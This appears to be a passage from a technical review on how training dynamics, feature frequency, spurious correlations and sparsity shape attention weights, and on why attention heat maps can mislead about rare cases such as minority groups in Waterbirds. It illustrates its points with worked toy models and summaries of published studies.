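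Queries and keys come from linear layers too, so Irie and colleagues describe ordinary attention as retrieval at two levels. The layers first draw on the training examples to form queries and keys, and the head then selects positions in the current text.

To see which training examples a network draws on, researchers trained a small network, which had no ordinary attention, to recognise handwritten digits. They recorded the inputs to its three linear layers at all 3,000 training steps, which gave 384,000 stored examples per layer. The network was 97% accurate. For one image of a 6 that it classified correctly, some training images of a 0 had weights at least as high as those of the best-matching images of a 6. But the total weight was higher for images of a 6 than for images of any other digit.

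Across the test set, the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer in 75% to 85% of correctly classified images, depending on the layer, and in 50% to 60% of misclassified ones. Both ranges are well above the 10% expected by chance, even though the totals leave out the error signals. Many moderately similar examples can therefore outweigh the few most similar ones, so someone who looked only at the largest weight could name the wrong digit even when the network was right.

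The order of training also matters. Irie and colleagues trained another network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It classified one clear image of a 1 as class 3, which stood for the digit 3 in the first dataset and for dresses in the second. In the last layer, the dress examples had the highest total attention weight. The digit examples were still part of the sum, but the later clothing examples interfered with them.

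### What single words predict

The gradient of an attention score depends on the value vectors and on how the rest of the network uses them. Before the network has learned anything about which words go with which outputs, training does not reliably favor attention to any position. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) therefore divide training into two approximate stages in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. In the first, the model learns what individual words predict while attention is still nearly even. In the second, attention moves to the words that predict the correct output.

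They tested this on recurrent networks for translation and text classification. For every position, they calculated the probability the network would give to the correct output if it attended to that position alone. They also trained networks with the attention weights fixed at equal values, so anything these networks learned about words could not have come from learned attention.

The table shows how often the word that received the most attention in a normal network was among the top 5% of words by this probability in a network with equal weights. It also shows this rate for the word with the greatest influence on the output, as measured by gradients. The last column shows the rate expected by chance.

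| Dataset | Most attended word | Most influential word | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 53% | 62% | 5% |
| AG News | 39% | 43% | 6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65% | 65% | 5% |
| SST | 20% | 22% | 8% |

For three translation datasets, the figures for attention were between 29% and 36%, compared with chance rates of 6% or 7%.

Attention weights and gradients therefore both tend to be largest for words that the model can learn about without learned attention. This explains why the two often agree even though the training objective doesn't reward agreement, and it fits the partial correlations that Jain and Wallace found. The agreement is some evidence that attention falls on predictive words, but weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures, because attention weights and gradients both depend on what the model learned about single words.

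Frequency has a large effect on the first stage. Snell and colleagues analysed a simplified model that averages the word vectors in a text and predicts the output from the average. When training starts, the probability that word $i$ gives to output $o$ changes at a rate of

$$2\,\big(C_{i,o} - \bar{C}_i\big).$$

$C_{i,o}$ counts how often the word and the output occur together, dividing each occurrence by the length of the text, and $\bar{C}_i$ is the average of this count over all outputs. IBM Model 1, a 1993 translation method, uses the same counts to match words between languages.

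Suppose every film review has 100 words and contains each of the following words at most once. With invented counts, the initial rates for "positive" are:

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Share positive | Initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 900 | 100 | 90% | 8 |
| luminous | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.08 |
| also | 10,400 | 9,600 | 52% | 8 |

"Brilliant" and "luminous" are equally good signs of a positive review, but the model learns about "brilliant" 100 times as fast. "Also" is almost useless as a sign, yet its association with positive reviews starts to grow as fast as that of "brilliant" because the word is so common. If a word like "the" were exactly as common in positive and negative reviews, its rate would be zero. The rates change during training. Snell and colleagues found that the simplified model eventually reaches the same word weights as an ordinary logistic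 regression, so frequency distorts the learned associations most at the start.

Snell and colleagues tested the order of learning more directly with a copying task. In one version, every input was a rearrangement of the same 40 words, so every input word occurred with every output word equally often, and the counts gave no information about which word should become which. Some of the 20 networks trained on this version failed to learn it. When the 40 words in each input came from a larger vocabulary of 60, all the networks succeeded. Both versions require the same attention pattern, so the failures suggest that attention had trouble forming when the model could not first learn about single words.

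Snell and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this account. In one toy task, a text was positive if it contained a certain keyword. When they trained a recurrent network for a long time with equal attention weights, the position that best predicted the label moved from the keyword to the end of the text, because the hidden states had carried the information there.

The best attention weights may give no weight to the position that best predicts the output on its own. In a constructed example with one correct output and two wrong ones, the first position gives the correct output a probability of 1/3, and the other two positions each give it less than 0.01. One of these two positions favours one wrong output and strongly rules out the other, and the second position does the reverse. Splitting attention evenly between these two positions makes both wrong outputs unlikely and raises the probability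 of the correct one to about 0.86. The best attention weights for this example leave out the first position. Such cases seem to be rare in real data, since in a translation model the most useful position to attend to was usually among the best single predictors.

### Dominant and rare features

Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, prove how training proceeds in a small transformer when one feature is much more common than the others. Each input is in effect a list of items with their prices, often with repeats, that ends with an item whose price the model has to predict. The prices change from list to list, so the model can't memorise them and has to attend to earlier entries for the same item.

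The model has one attention layer, and its value at each entry is the price. Huang and colleagues assume that the items' vectors do not overlap, that the lists are long, and that training uses the exact average loss over all possible lists. One item is dominant, meaning its share of entries stays roughly constant however many kinds of item there are, and the other items split the rest about equally. The model starts with equal weights on all entries.

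For a list that asks about item $k$, the difference $v_j - o_i$ in the general gradient is the correct price minus the predicted price if entry $j$ is also for item $k$. The gradient of the squared loss is the same difference with its sign reversed. The score for matching entries therefore grows at a rate of

$$p_k \times A_k \times E_k,$$

where $p_k$ is how often the model has to price item $k$, $A_k$ is the total attention on matching entries, and $E_k$ is the average squared error.

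Suppose apples make up 50% of the entries and fifty other fruits, including pears, make up 1% each. If the prices are independent with variance 1, the initial rate for apples is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.255 \approx 0.064$. For pears it is $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 1.235 \approx 0.00012$, about 500 times slower. Frequency enters the rate twice, because pears are rarely the item in question and rarely appear in the list. The larger error for pears offsets only a small part of this effect.

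Learning to price apples converges directly because the untrained model already puts half its attention on apple entries for an apple query. Learning to price pears takes four phases. At first, half the attention for a pear query also goes to apple entries, which gives the wrong price. In this example, the score between a pear query and an apple entry falls about ten times as fast as the score between a pear query and a pear entry rises, so in the first phase attention mainly moves away from apples.

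As the weight on apples shrinks, they affect the prediction less, and their score falls more slowly. In the second phase, the growing score for pears becomes the main influence. In the third, attention on pears grows rapidly because it grows in proportion to its current size. Once pears have a substantial share, they enter the final phase of convergence, where apples started.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the error becomes almost zero for every item and nearly all the attention goes to matching entries. For rare items, the number of training steps they prove sufficient grows slightly faster than the square of the number of items, but for the dominant item it does not depend on that number. So frequency affects when the model learns each pattern, although the final attention patterns are equally accurate. If training stops early, the model may have learned the right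 attention only for common items, which is one way it can fail on minority cases.

This example also provides a baseline for attention totals like those De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated for words. An untrained model puts 50% of its attention on apples only because they fill half the list, and training then reduces this share for every query about another fruit.

The proof covers a very simple model. Its values are correct from the start, so it skips the stage in which a network learns what words predict. Unlike the model, real networks have features that overlap, and they train on finite data.

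### Why weights sharpen

Huang and colleagues' model eventually puts nearly all its attention on matching entries, but softmax can never give a position a weight of exactly 1. The weight approaches 1 only if the gap between that position's score and the others keeps growing. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first weight is 0.48. Multiplying all the scores by 5 raises it to 0.98 without changing their order.

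In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) analyse this growth in a model with one learned query. They hold the final prediction layer fixed, so each token supports the correct label by a fixed amount. They prove that, under certain conditions, the query vector's length grows without limit while its direction settles. This final direction separates the selected tokens from the others by the widest possible margin, as in a support vector machine, a standard classification method.

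Longer training can concentrate the weights further even after the model's ranking of tokens has stopped changing. One model's heat map may therefore be sharper than another's only because that model trained for longer.

Training also may not select the most useful token. Depending on where training starts, the query can settle on a token that supports the label better than its closest competitors but less well than some other token in the text. Tarzanagh and colleagues call such tokens locally optimal. They show that if training starts close enough to a solution that selects such a token, attention will concentrate on that token.

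In one experiment, researchers trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for 400 passes through the data. They tracked the attention from the classification token, averaged over 12 heads, and measured its spread as one divided by the sum of the squared weights. The attention was diffuse at first and gradually concentrated on fewer patches as the combined key and query matrix grew, as the theory predicts. This is evidence that attention can sharpen with training time, but it comes from one model, and the experiment doesn't show whether attention sharpened because the scores grew or because the model kept learning which patches matter.

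The loss function also influences which examples shape attention. With the logistic loss, a common choice for classification, examples that the model classifies confidently have little effect on later steps. If the selected token supports the correct label by 5 units in one example and by 1 in another, Tarzanagh and colleagues' approximation makes the second example's influence about eight times as strong. This partly offsets the effect of frequency, because common examples lose influence once the model classifies them well. Penalties that act on attention can also sharpen the weights, whether or not this improves performance on the task.

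### Repetition, importance and chance

These theories predict gradual changes in attention, but performance can improve suddenly. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified attention layer on sequences in which only the last position mattered. The layer had to learn both where to attend and how to turn the relevant vector into the correct output. With 512 positions, the relevant one starts with a weight of about 0.002, so the loss hardly changes for a long time.

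As in Snell and colleagues' account, the attention scores began to grow only after the output weights had learned something. Better output weights then made attention to the right position more useful, and increasing that attention improved the output weights further. This feedback made the loss fall suddenly.

The initial plateau was about half as long when the relevant vector appeared twice in the same sequence. Zucchet and colleagues also repeated the same vector in the relevant position across many sequences. If it appeared there half the time and each vector had 64 components, the plateau would be about a quarter as long by their formula. The model learned the frequent case quickly, which increased its attention to the relevant position, and it then learned the other cases faster too. The plateau was shorter even when they tested the model on sequences without the repeated vector.

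Frequent inputs can help a model find an attention pattern that also works for rare ones. But the advantage was temporary, because learning with this kind of repetition was slower in the long run. Repetition also shortened the plateau in small standard transformers, though the exact relationships differed. These more realistic models could also overfit to the repeated cases.

Frequency is only one of the things that determine what a model learns first. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, held frequency constant. In their task, the next token depends on twelve earlier positions, divided into three groups of four. All three groups are present for every prediction, but each affects the next token by a different amount.

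A transformer with three heads learned the groups in order of their effect. At first, all three heads attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and eventually each head attended to a different one. Someone who examined the model early would see all three heads attending to the same four positions and might conclude that the other eight didn't matter. When the researchers made the groups equally influential, the model learned a random one first, then the other two together.

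The amount of data had a similar effect. Models trained on smaller datasets completed fewer stages. With 600 training samples, attention concentrated on the two most influential groups and gave very little weight to the third. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) found a comparable pattern in small versions of BERT, where heads that track grammatical relations appeared rather suddenly as the training set grew.

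Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simpler attention model in the limit of very large vectors. As the amount of data grew, its heads recovered the strongest features first and the weakest last. With little data and weak penalties on large weights, the heads could differ just because they had fitted random variation in the training set. Distinct attention patterns therefore don't prove that each head has learned something real. The analysis depends on an unproven assumption from statistical physics, but numerical experiments agreed with its predictions.

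Chance also affects larger language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines the Pythia models, which come in several sizes with ten random starting points each. Models of the same size differed widely in when they learned to continue a repeated sequence, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models tended to learn it earlier.

These models succeeded abruptly, at the same time as new attention patterns appeared. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after a model succeeded into the version saved just before. This recovered most of the improvement, so the model was using the new patterns, and lacking them had held it back. In the one-layer model described earlier, where the entropy of two heads fell together with the loss on one row, different starting points changed the order in which the model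 learned the rows. Every row depended on the same number of input positions, so the order is unlikely to reveal much about how useful each row was.

Text length also affects how concentrated attention is, and this effect is easy to confuse with that of training duration. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, then measured each model's attention on texts of 8,192 tokens. Models trained on longer sequences had a larger share of attention weights close to zero.

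Muhtar and colleagues kept total computation equal, so the models trained on longer sequences took fewer steps. Their result therefore can't show that attention becomes sparser with more steps. It may also partly reflect how models handle unfamiliar lengths, since the test texts were 32 times as long as anything the first model had trained on.

### What concentration is evidence of

A model may give "he" and "surgery" equal attention weights in a surgeon's biography because both words were useful during training. But "he" could have a much weaker link to the occupation and still receive the same weight because that link appeared in far more training examples.

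If a head's attention was even before training and later concentrates on a pattern, this is evidence that attending to the pattern, or to something that occurs with it, reduced the loss at some point in training. The evidence is stronger if the same pattern gains weight from several random starting points, because chance is then a less likely explanation. The degree of concentration is much weaker evidence of how useful the pattern is, because it also depends on how often the pattern occurred, how early the model learned it and how long training lasted.

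## What common patterns hide about rare cases

The fifth premise is that a model does the same thing on rare inputs as on common ones, even though common examples influence attention most during training. We can test this premise with a model that has only two positions.

### A model with two positions

Each example has a label $y$, either 1 or −1, and two positions whose values have size $c$ and opposite signs. In 90% of examples, the value at position 1 has the same sign as the label. In the other 10%, the minority cases, the value at position 2 has the same sign as the label. The model multiplies each value by its attention weight, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the sum.

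Suppose first that the attention scores are the same in every example, so position 1 always has the same weight $a$. In a majority case, the output in the direction of the correct label is

$$m = a\,c - (1-a)\,c = (2a-1)\,c.$$

A prediction is correct when its margin is positive. If the margin is $m$ in a majority case, it is $-m$ in a minority case, because the values have swapped signs. The model therefore can't be right about both groups.

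With the logistic loss, average-loss training minimises

$$L(m) = 0.9\,\ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,\ln(1+e^{m}).$$

The derivative is zero when $e^m = 9$, so training seeks a margin of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. At that margin the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that position 1 indicates, which is exactly how often that position is right. The corresponding weight is

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln 9}{2c}.$$

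The weight on position 1 is 0.77 for $c = 4$ and 0.61 for $c = 10$. For $c = 1$, the margin can't exceed 1, so training pushes the weight as close to 1 as it can. All three models get every minority case wrong. The models with $c = 4$ and $c = 10$ give identical probabilities for every example, although the heat map for $c = 4$ shows a clear preference for position 1 and the one for $c = 10$ looks almost balanced.

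Group-robust training gives groups that are rare or have high loss more influence than their frequency would. It can weight the two groups equally or minimise the higher of their two losses. Here both versions lead to a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other. The output is then 0 in every example, so the model predicts nothing. Loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69 on minority cases and rises from 0.11 to 0.69 on majority cases.

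If the query identifies which group an example belongs to, the model can use different scores for each group. Training then moves the weight on position 1 towards 1 in majority cases and towards 0 in minority cases, and the model predicts every example correctly. Average-loss training is enough for this, although the minority scores at first change only a ninth as fast because minority examples are a ninth as common.

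| Model | Weight on position 1, majority | Weight on position 1, minority | Average weight | Minority cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores, average loss, $c = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Shared scores, average loss, $c = 4$ | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Shared scores, average loss, $c = 10$ | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Shared scores, groups equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no prediction |
| Query reveals the group | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 100% |

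For $c = 4$ and $c = 10$, the model that is always right puts more weight on the majority position, on average, than the model with shared scores, which fails on every minority case. The accurate model's attention is also more concentrated for $c = 4$, with entropy close to 0, compared with 0.53 nats in each example for the other model. Someone who took heavy attention to the majority pattern as a sign of bias would therefore reject the accurate model.

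### Averages over groups

The average attention weight can also be the same for a good model and a bad one. If $c$ is about 2.75, average-loss training with shared scores gives position 1 a weight of 0.9 in every example. The model whose query reveals the group gives position 1 a weight of 1 in 90% of examples and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.9.

If $p$ is the share of majority cases, the average weight is

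$$\bar{a} = p\,a_{\text{maj}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{min}}.$$

If the majority makes up 90% of cases ($p = 0.9$) and the average attention weight is 0.9, the minority's weight could be anything from 0 to 1, and the majority's between 0.89 and 1. The rarer the minority, the less it affects the average. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, so moving all the attention in their biographies from one word to another would change each word's average weight over all surgeons by only 0.146.

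Researchers should therefore report weights for each group, not just the average. They should also report accuracy for each group, because the weights alone don't show whether an attention pattern leads to the right answer. In the table above, a minority weight of 0 is correct only because of the values at the two positions.

An attention head can behave very differently from one image to another. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) divided one head's attention to the top-left corner of chest X-rays, where hospitals often print text, by its attention to the lungs. This ratio averaged 57.5 in 123 images and 0.77 in the other 77, so the overall average of about 36 describes neither group. They split the images at a ratio of 2, which guarantees some difference between the groups, but not one this large.

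### Birds and their backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, but this correlation is spurious because the background has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Even if attention completely reversed in that group, average attention over the whole training set would change by only about 0.01.

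Researchers usually report the accuracy of the worst group as well as the average. According to *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), training to minimize average loss reaches a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on Waterbirds, and rebalancing the training with the true group labels raises it to 85.8%. The paper's method infers the groups without labels by slightly altering each training image and checking whether a trained model changes its prediction. Rebalancing with these inferred groups gives 80.8%.

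Group-robust training works here, although it was useless in the two-position model, because every image contains a bird. We can add something similar to the model with $c = 4$, in the form of a third position whose value always has the correct sign but a size of only 0.5. With shared scores, average-loss training puts about 0.56 of the weight on this reliable position and 0.44 on position 1. The margin in minority cases is then

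$$0.56 \times 0.5 - 0.44 \times 4 \approx -1.5,$$

so all of them are still wrong, even though the reliable position has the most weight. Minimising the worse group's loss moves all the weight to the reliable position and makes every prediction correct. Group-robust training can thus help a model rely on a feature that works for all groups, but it can't supply one if the model has none.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, trained several vision transformers on Waterbirds to minimize average loss. Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on pretraining. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 12.8 million images, reached 89.3%, while one with the same architecture, pretrained on 1.3 million images with somewhat different training methods, reached only 44.6%. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 96.8% and 85.9%.

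Ghosal and colleagues then applied attention rollout to the better model. Patches throughout the image attended most to patches on the bird, such as the beak or claws. This was true even for a waterbird on land, which suggests that the model handles at least some minority cases by attending to the bird.

But the maps are weak evidence for this. They show selected images, and rollout ignores the value vectors. They also leave out the classification token, which the model uses for its prediction. A map in which background patches attend to the bird therefore doesn't show how much information the classification token takes from the bird or the background.

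An intervention on the same model gives better evidence. Ghosal and colleagues stopped patches from attending beyond a set distance but let the classification token attend everywhere. As they shortened the distance, worst-group accuracy fell steadily, and at the shortest distance the model misclassified every example in the smallest group. Correct predictions for this group therefore depend on long-range attention. Some of the drop may come from the restriction itself, since the model was not trained with it.

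### Where typical cases can't help

In a picture of a waterbird on water, an attention head that responds to the bird and a head that responds to the water both support the correct label. Looking at many such pictures doesn't separate the two influences, because they always favor the same label. In a picture of a waterbird on land, they favor different labels, and the prediction depends on which is stronger.

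*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement to identify heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method splits the score for a class into contributions from individual heads, which depend on both attention weights and values, and records which head contributes most in each image. It then compares the minority images that the model gets wrong with those it gets right. A head that is more prominent in the errors probably carries information about the background, and one that is more prominent in the correct predictions probably carries information about the bird.

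To correct the model, Yeo and colleagues replace the output of each background head with its average over the dataset and strengthen the bird heads. They report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other methods that need no further training. Because the method makes both changes, the gain doesn't show how much comes from replacing the background heads' output.

Heat maps can also differ between groups that nobody has labelled. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) automatically sorts images into easy and hard groups and draws maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients rather than attention weights. For waterbirds, the maps highlight the water and the wake behind the bird in the easy group, but the bird's body in the hard group. The paper maps only five random images per group, but a sample drawn mainly from easy images would have misrepresented the hard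 ones.

Group-robust training doesn't necessarily produce a saliency map that looks right. In the Grad-CAM maps of *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), a model trained to minimise average loss relies heavily on the background, while one trained to minimise the worst group's loss captures only part of the bird.

Averages can hide whole classes as well as groups within them. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) removed one patch at a time from photographs and recorded how much the model's confidence in the correct class dropped. They divided the largest drop from a patch outside the box marking the object by the largest drop from a patch inside it. Across the photographs that all their models classified correctly, this ratio averaged 0.64 for a model trained with labels,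 so the object usually mattered most. But the ratio was 4.99 for space bars, 3.84 for hockey pucks and 3.35 for ping-pong balls.

The same three classes had the highest ratios in two models with the same architecture but different training. A high ratio isn't always a fault. For example, the rest of a keyboard lies outside the box around a space bar, but a model can sensibly use it to find the space bar. Kang and colleagues therefore treat the ratio as a measure of reliance on the surroundings, which may or may not be spurious. They measured influence on the prediction by removing patches, so their results don't depend on interpreting attention weights.

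### Learning the majority first

Why would a network use the background when the bird is the better clue? Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a two-layer network without attention. Each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, such as the bird, a spurious feature $v_s$, such as the background, and some noise. Early in training, the contributions of the two features to the output grow at rates proportional to

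$$\frac{n_c}{n}\,\lVert v_c \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}\,\lVert v_s \rVert^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $n_c$ is the number in class $c$. The spurious feature occurs in $n_{c,s}$ examples of class $c$ and $n_{c',s}$ examples of the other class, $c'$.

Suppose the classes are equally common and 90% of the images in each have that class's typical background. The bird's factor is 0.5 and the background's is $0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40$, so the background's contribution grows faster if its squared length is more than 1.25 times the bird's. If only 60% of images had the typical background, its factor would be 0.10 and its squared length would have to be more than five times the bird's. When groups are strongly imbalanced, a feature only slightly stronger than the core feature can therefore dominate early.

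Yang and colleagues also prove that, a little later in training, the bird's contribution in majority examples stays small if the minority is small and the background varies less, relative to its strength, than the bird does. If the background's relative variation is a tenth of the bird's, their bound on this contribution is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1 or −1. This ignores terms that vanish for large networks and datasets. A map from these examples would then show a model that hardly uses the bird, but the result doesn't cover how the model will treat the minority after further training.

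Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, reach a closely related result. If $\alpha$ is the share of majority examples, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, the spurious feature leads early in training when

$$\beta^s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

With a 90% majority, this again requires the spurious feature to be more than 1.25 times as strong. During this early period, the expected loss is below $\ln 2$ for majority examples and above it for minority examples. A loss of $\ln 2$ corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of one half, so the model does worse than guessing on the minority.

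Many methods use the loss to score how difficult each training example is. Fazla and Hashemi point out that this score mainly reflects the background, so an ordinary bird on an unusual background can appear harder than an unusual bird on an ordinary one. They train one network to exaggerate the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first misses, then score each example separately with each network. A standard model trained on 10% of Waterbirds, chosen using both scores, had 11.33% higher worst-group accuracy than one trained on the full dataset. A single attention average has the same weakness as a single difficulty score, because it combines two things that can vary independently.

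The delay also appears in trained transformers. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' models, the average training loss was close to zero after 20 passes through the data, but the loss on minority examples took 40 passes to level off. Average test accuracy stopped improving after 30 passes, while accuracy on minority examples kept rising until about 50.

### Memorised exceptions

A model can also get rare training examples right without learning anything that works for new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes models that often classified every minority training example correctly. On test data from one artificial dataset, accuracy averaged about 50% across groups and was near 0% for the worst group, which means the models got nearly all majority examples right and nearly all minority examples wrong. The two-position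 model with shared scores had the same result, but here the training accuracy would have hidden it.

You, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to find where a network stores such exceptions in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50, an image network without attention, on Waterbirds. For each group, they set the one to three channels (which they call neurons) with the largest gradients or weights to zero and measured the change in training accuracy. Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 percentage points for a minority group and at most 2.15 for a majority group. Minority accuracy on test images stayed fairly stable, so these channels seem to help with particular training images more than with minority images in general.

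The contrast between groups is suggestive, but it may partly reflect the model's original accuracy on each group. The unaltered model correctly classified about 97% of majority training images but only 48% and 70% of those in the two minority groups. A group with middling accuracy probably has more images close to the boundary between the two classes, where any disturbance can change the prediction. A single image also shifts the smallest group's percentage by 1.8 points.

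You, Dai and colleagues also tested whether preventing this kind of memorisation helps. At the start of each round of further training, they copied the network without the top 0.01% of its neurons and trained the original to produce features similar to the copy's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 16.87% for ResNet-50 and 23.83% for a small vision transformer. But the method also emphasises difficult examples more, which could explain some of the improvement even if memorisation did not cause the original errors.

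Attention weights may not show why a model gets a rare training example right. If a few neurons outside the attention layers correct the answer for that example, its attention heat map could look exactly like the map of a new minority case that the model gets wrong. Group averages of attention weights should come from examples the model has not trained on.

### Stable and temporary patterns

Groups can also be periods of time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reformulating CTR Prediction*, study models that predict whether a user will click on an item. They argue that a model trained to minimize average loss learns any pair of features that was associated with clicks in the past, even if the pair's effect won't last. In their example, stock level and product category together affect clicks strongly during the Covid-19 lockdown but much less afterwards.

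Their method, disentangled invariant learning, divides past data into periods and separates stable effects from temporary ones. The lighter of its two versions gives each pair of fields one weight for all periods and another for each period $t$:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i<j} \big(\alpha^{s}_{ij} + \alpha^{t}_{ij}\big)\, u_i \cdot u_j.$$

The vector $u_i$ represents field $i$, $\alpha^s_{ij}$ is the stable weight, and $\alpha^t_{ij}$ is the weight for period $t$. The model uses both weights during training but predicts future clicks with the stable weights alone. Unlike softmax attention weights, these interaction weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. They are the same for every user and item in a period.

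Suppose stock and category have a stable weight of 0.1 and an extra 0.5 during the lockdown. A model with a single weight, trained mostly on lockdown data, would learn a value near 0.6 and keep using it afterwards. The separated model would go back to 0.1.

Fitting the training data isn't enough to separate the stable weight from the period weights, because adding 0.2 to the stable weight and subtracting 0.2 from every period's weight leaves every training prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term that favours period weights that predict other periods badly. When training the stable weights, they give more influence to periods with a high loss and penalise differences in loss between periods.

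They compared this method with others on film ratings from Douban and MovieLens, training on early periods and testing on later ones. The table shows the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Group-robust training here prioritizes the period with the highest loss.

| Method | Douban | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine, average loss | 0.7959 | 0.7158 |
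| The same with softmax attention over pairs | 0.8055 | 0.7095 |
| Group-robust training | 0.8006 | 0.7133 |
| Disentangled, full version | 0.8081 | 0.7162 |
| Disentangled, lighter version | 0.8089 | 0.7171 |

The lighter version did best on both datasets, but it beat group-robust training by only 0.0083 on one and 0.0038 on the other. On MovieLens it barely improved on the plain factorization machine, and the model with attention did worse than the plain machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations may dominate models that learn from past clicks which pairs matter.

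They also altered ten days of advertising clicks from the company Avazu, because it is hard to know which patterns in real data are spurious. In one version, they added two identical features that matched the click label 76% of the time on average over the five training days, but only 15% of the time over the three test days. Both disentangled versions kept an AUC above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, and did substantially better than the other methods, most of which were near or below 0.5. Group-robust training also did well.

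In the other version, the added features did affect clicks, but the effect weakened and then reversed over the ten days. The disentangled versions again did best, and group-robust training did poorly. Zhang and colleagues think this training may have learned effects specific to the worst period because it concentrated on that period. These tests are better evidence that the method can separate stable from temporary patterns than the small differences on film ratings are, although the reversals are larger than one would expect in most real data.

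Whether a link looks stable depends on how one divides the data. The link between "surgeon" and "man" could hold in every year of a collection of biographies and still be wrong for every female surgeon. A method that compares years would count this link as stable and keep it. To find the problem, one would have to compare men's biographies with women's.

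## How other training objectives change what the weights mean

Group-robust training changes which examples count most, but a model can still place its attention wherever that lowers the loss. The sixth premise is that the training objective left the attention weights free in this way. This premise is least likely to hold when researchers add a term to the objective that rewards a certain kind of attention map, usually to make the map easier to read. The extra term may then be why a map looks tidy. An objective with no such term can also change attention, either through another penalty, such as the balance penalty in the bracket models, or by giving the network a different task.

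### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every position some weight. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo proposed in 2016, can give a position exactly zero. It chooses the weights closest to the raw scores:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - s \rVert^2,$$

where $p$ can be any list of non-negative weights that sum to 1. For scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while sparsemax gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. Sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when the scores are 0.6, 0, 0 and 0. Two models can therefore have identical heat maps although one prefers the first position much more strongly. An entropy penalty is another way to concentrate attention. It adds the entropy of the weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss, so training accepts slightly worse predictions in exchange for a sharper map.

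A prediction can depend on many words even when attention falls on only a few positions. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) examined this in recurrent and transformer-based classifiers of film reviews and newsgroup posts, using a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity. The weights agreed better with the importance of the hidden states than with the importance of the words at the same positions. Each hidden state also depended on many words. On a scale from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence), the recurrent models scored 0.72 on IMDB with sparsemax and 0.71 with softmax. Sparse attention thus selected a few hidden states, each of which could contain information from much of the text.

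On IMDB, the correlation between attention weights and word importance fell as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues took this as a sign that sparsity may make the weights less faithful, but part of the fall could come from the measure. They used a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties, and all words with zero weight are tied. If only 5 words in a 180-word review had any weight, and they were the five most important words in the correct order, this version of τ would still be only about 0.23.

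Meister and colleagues write that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report are negative, which would mean the opposite under their own definition of the sparsity setting. This result is therefore also hard to interpret. The finding about hidden states doesn't have these problems, and it is enough to show that few attention weights need not mean few important words. Meister and colleagues also note a contrary result from 2020, when Treviso and Martins found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions, as measured by a method of their own.

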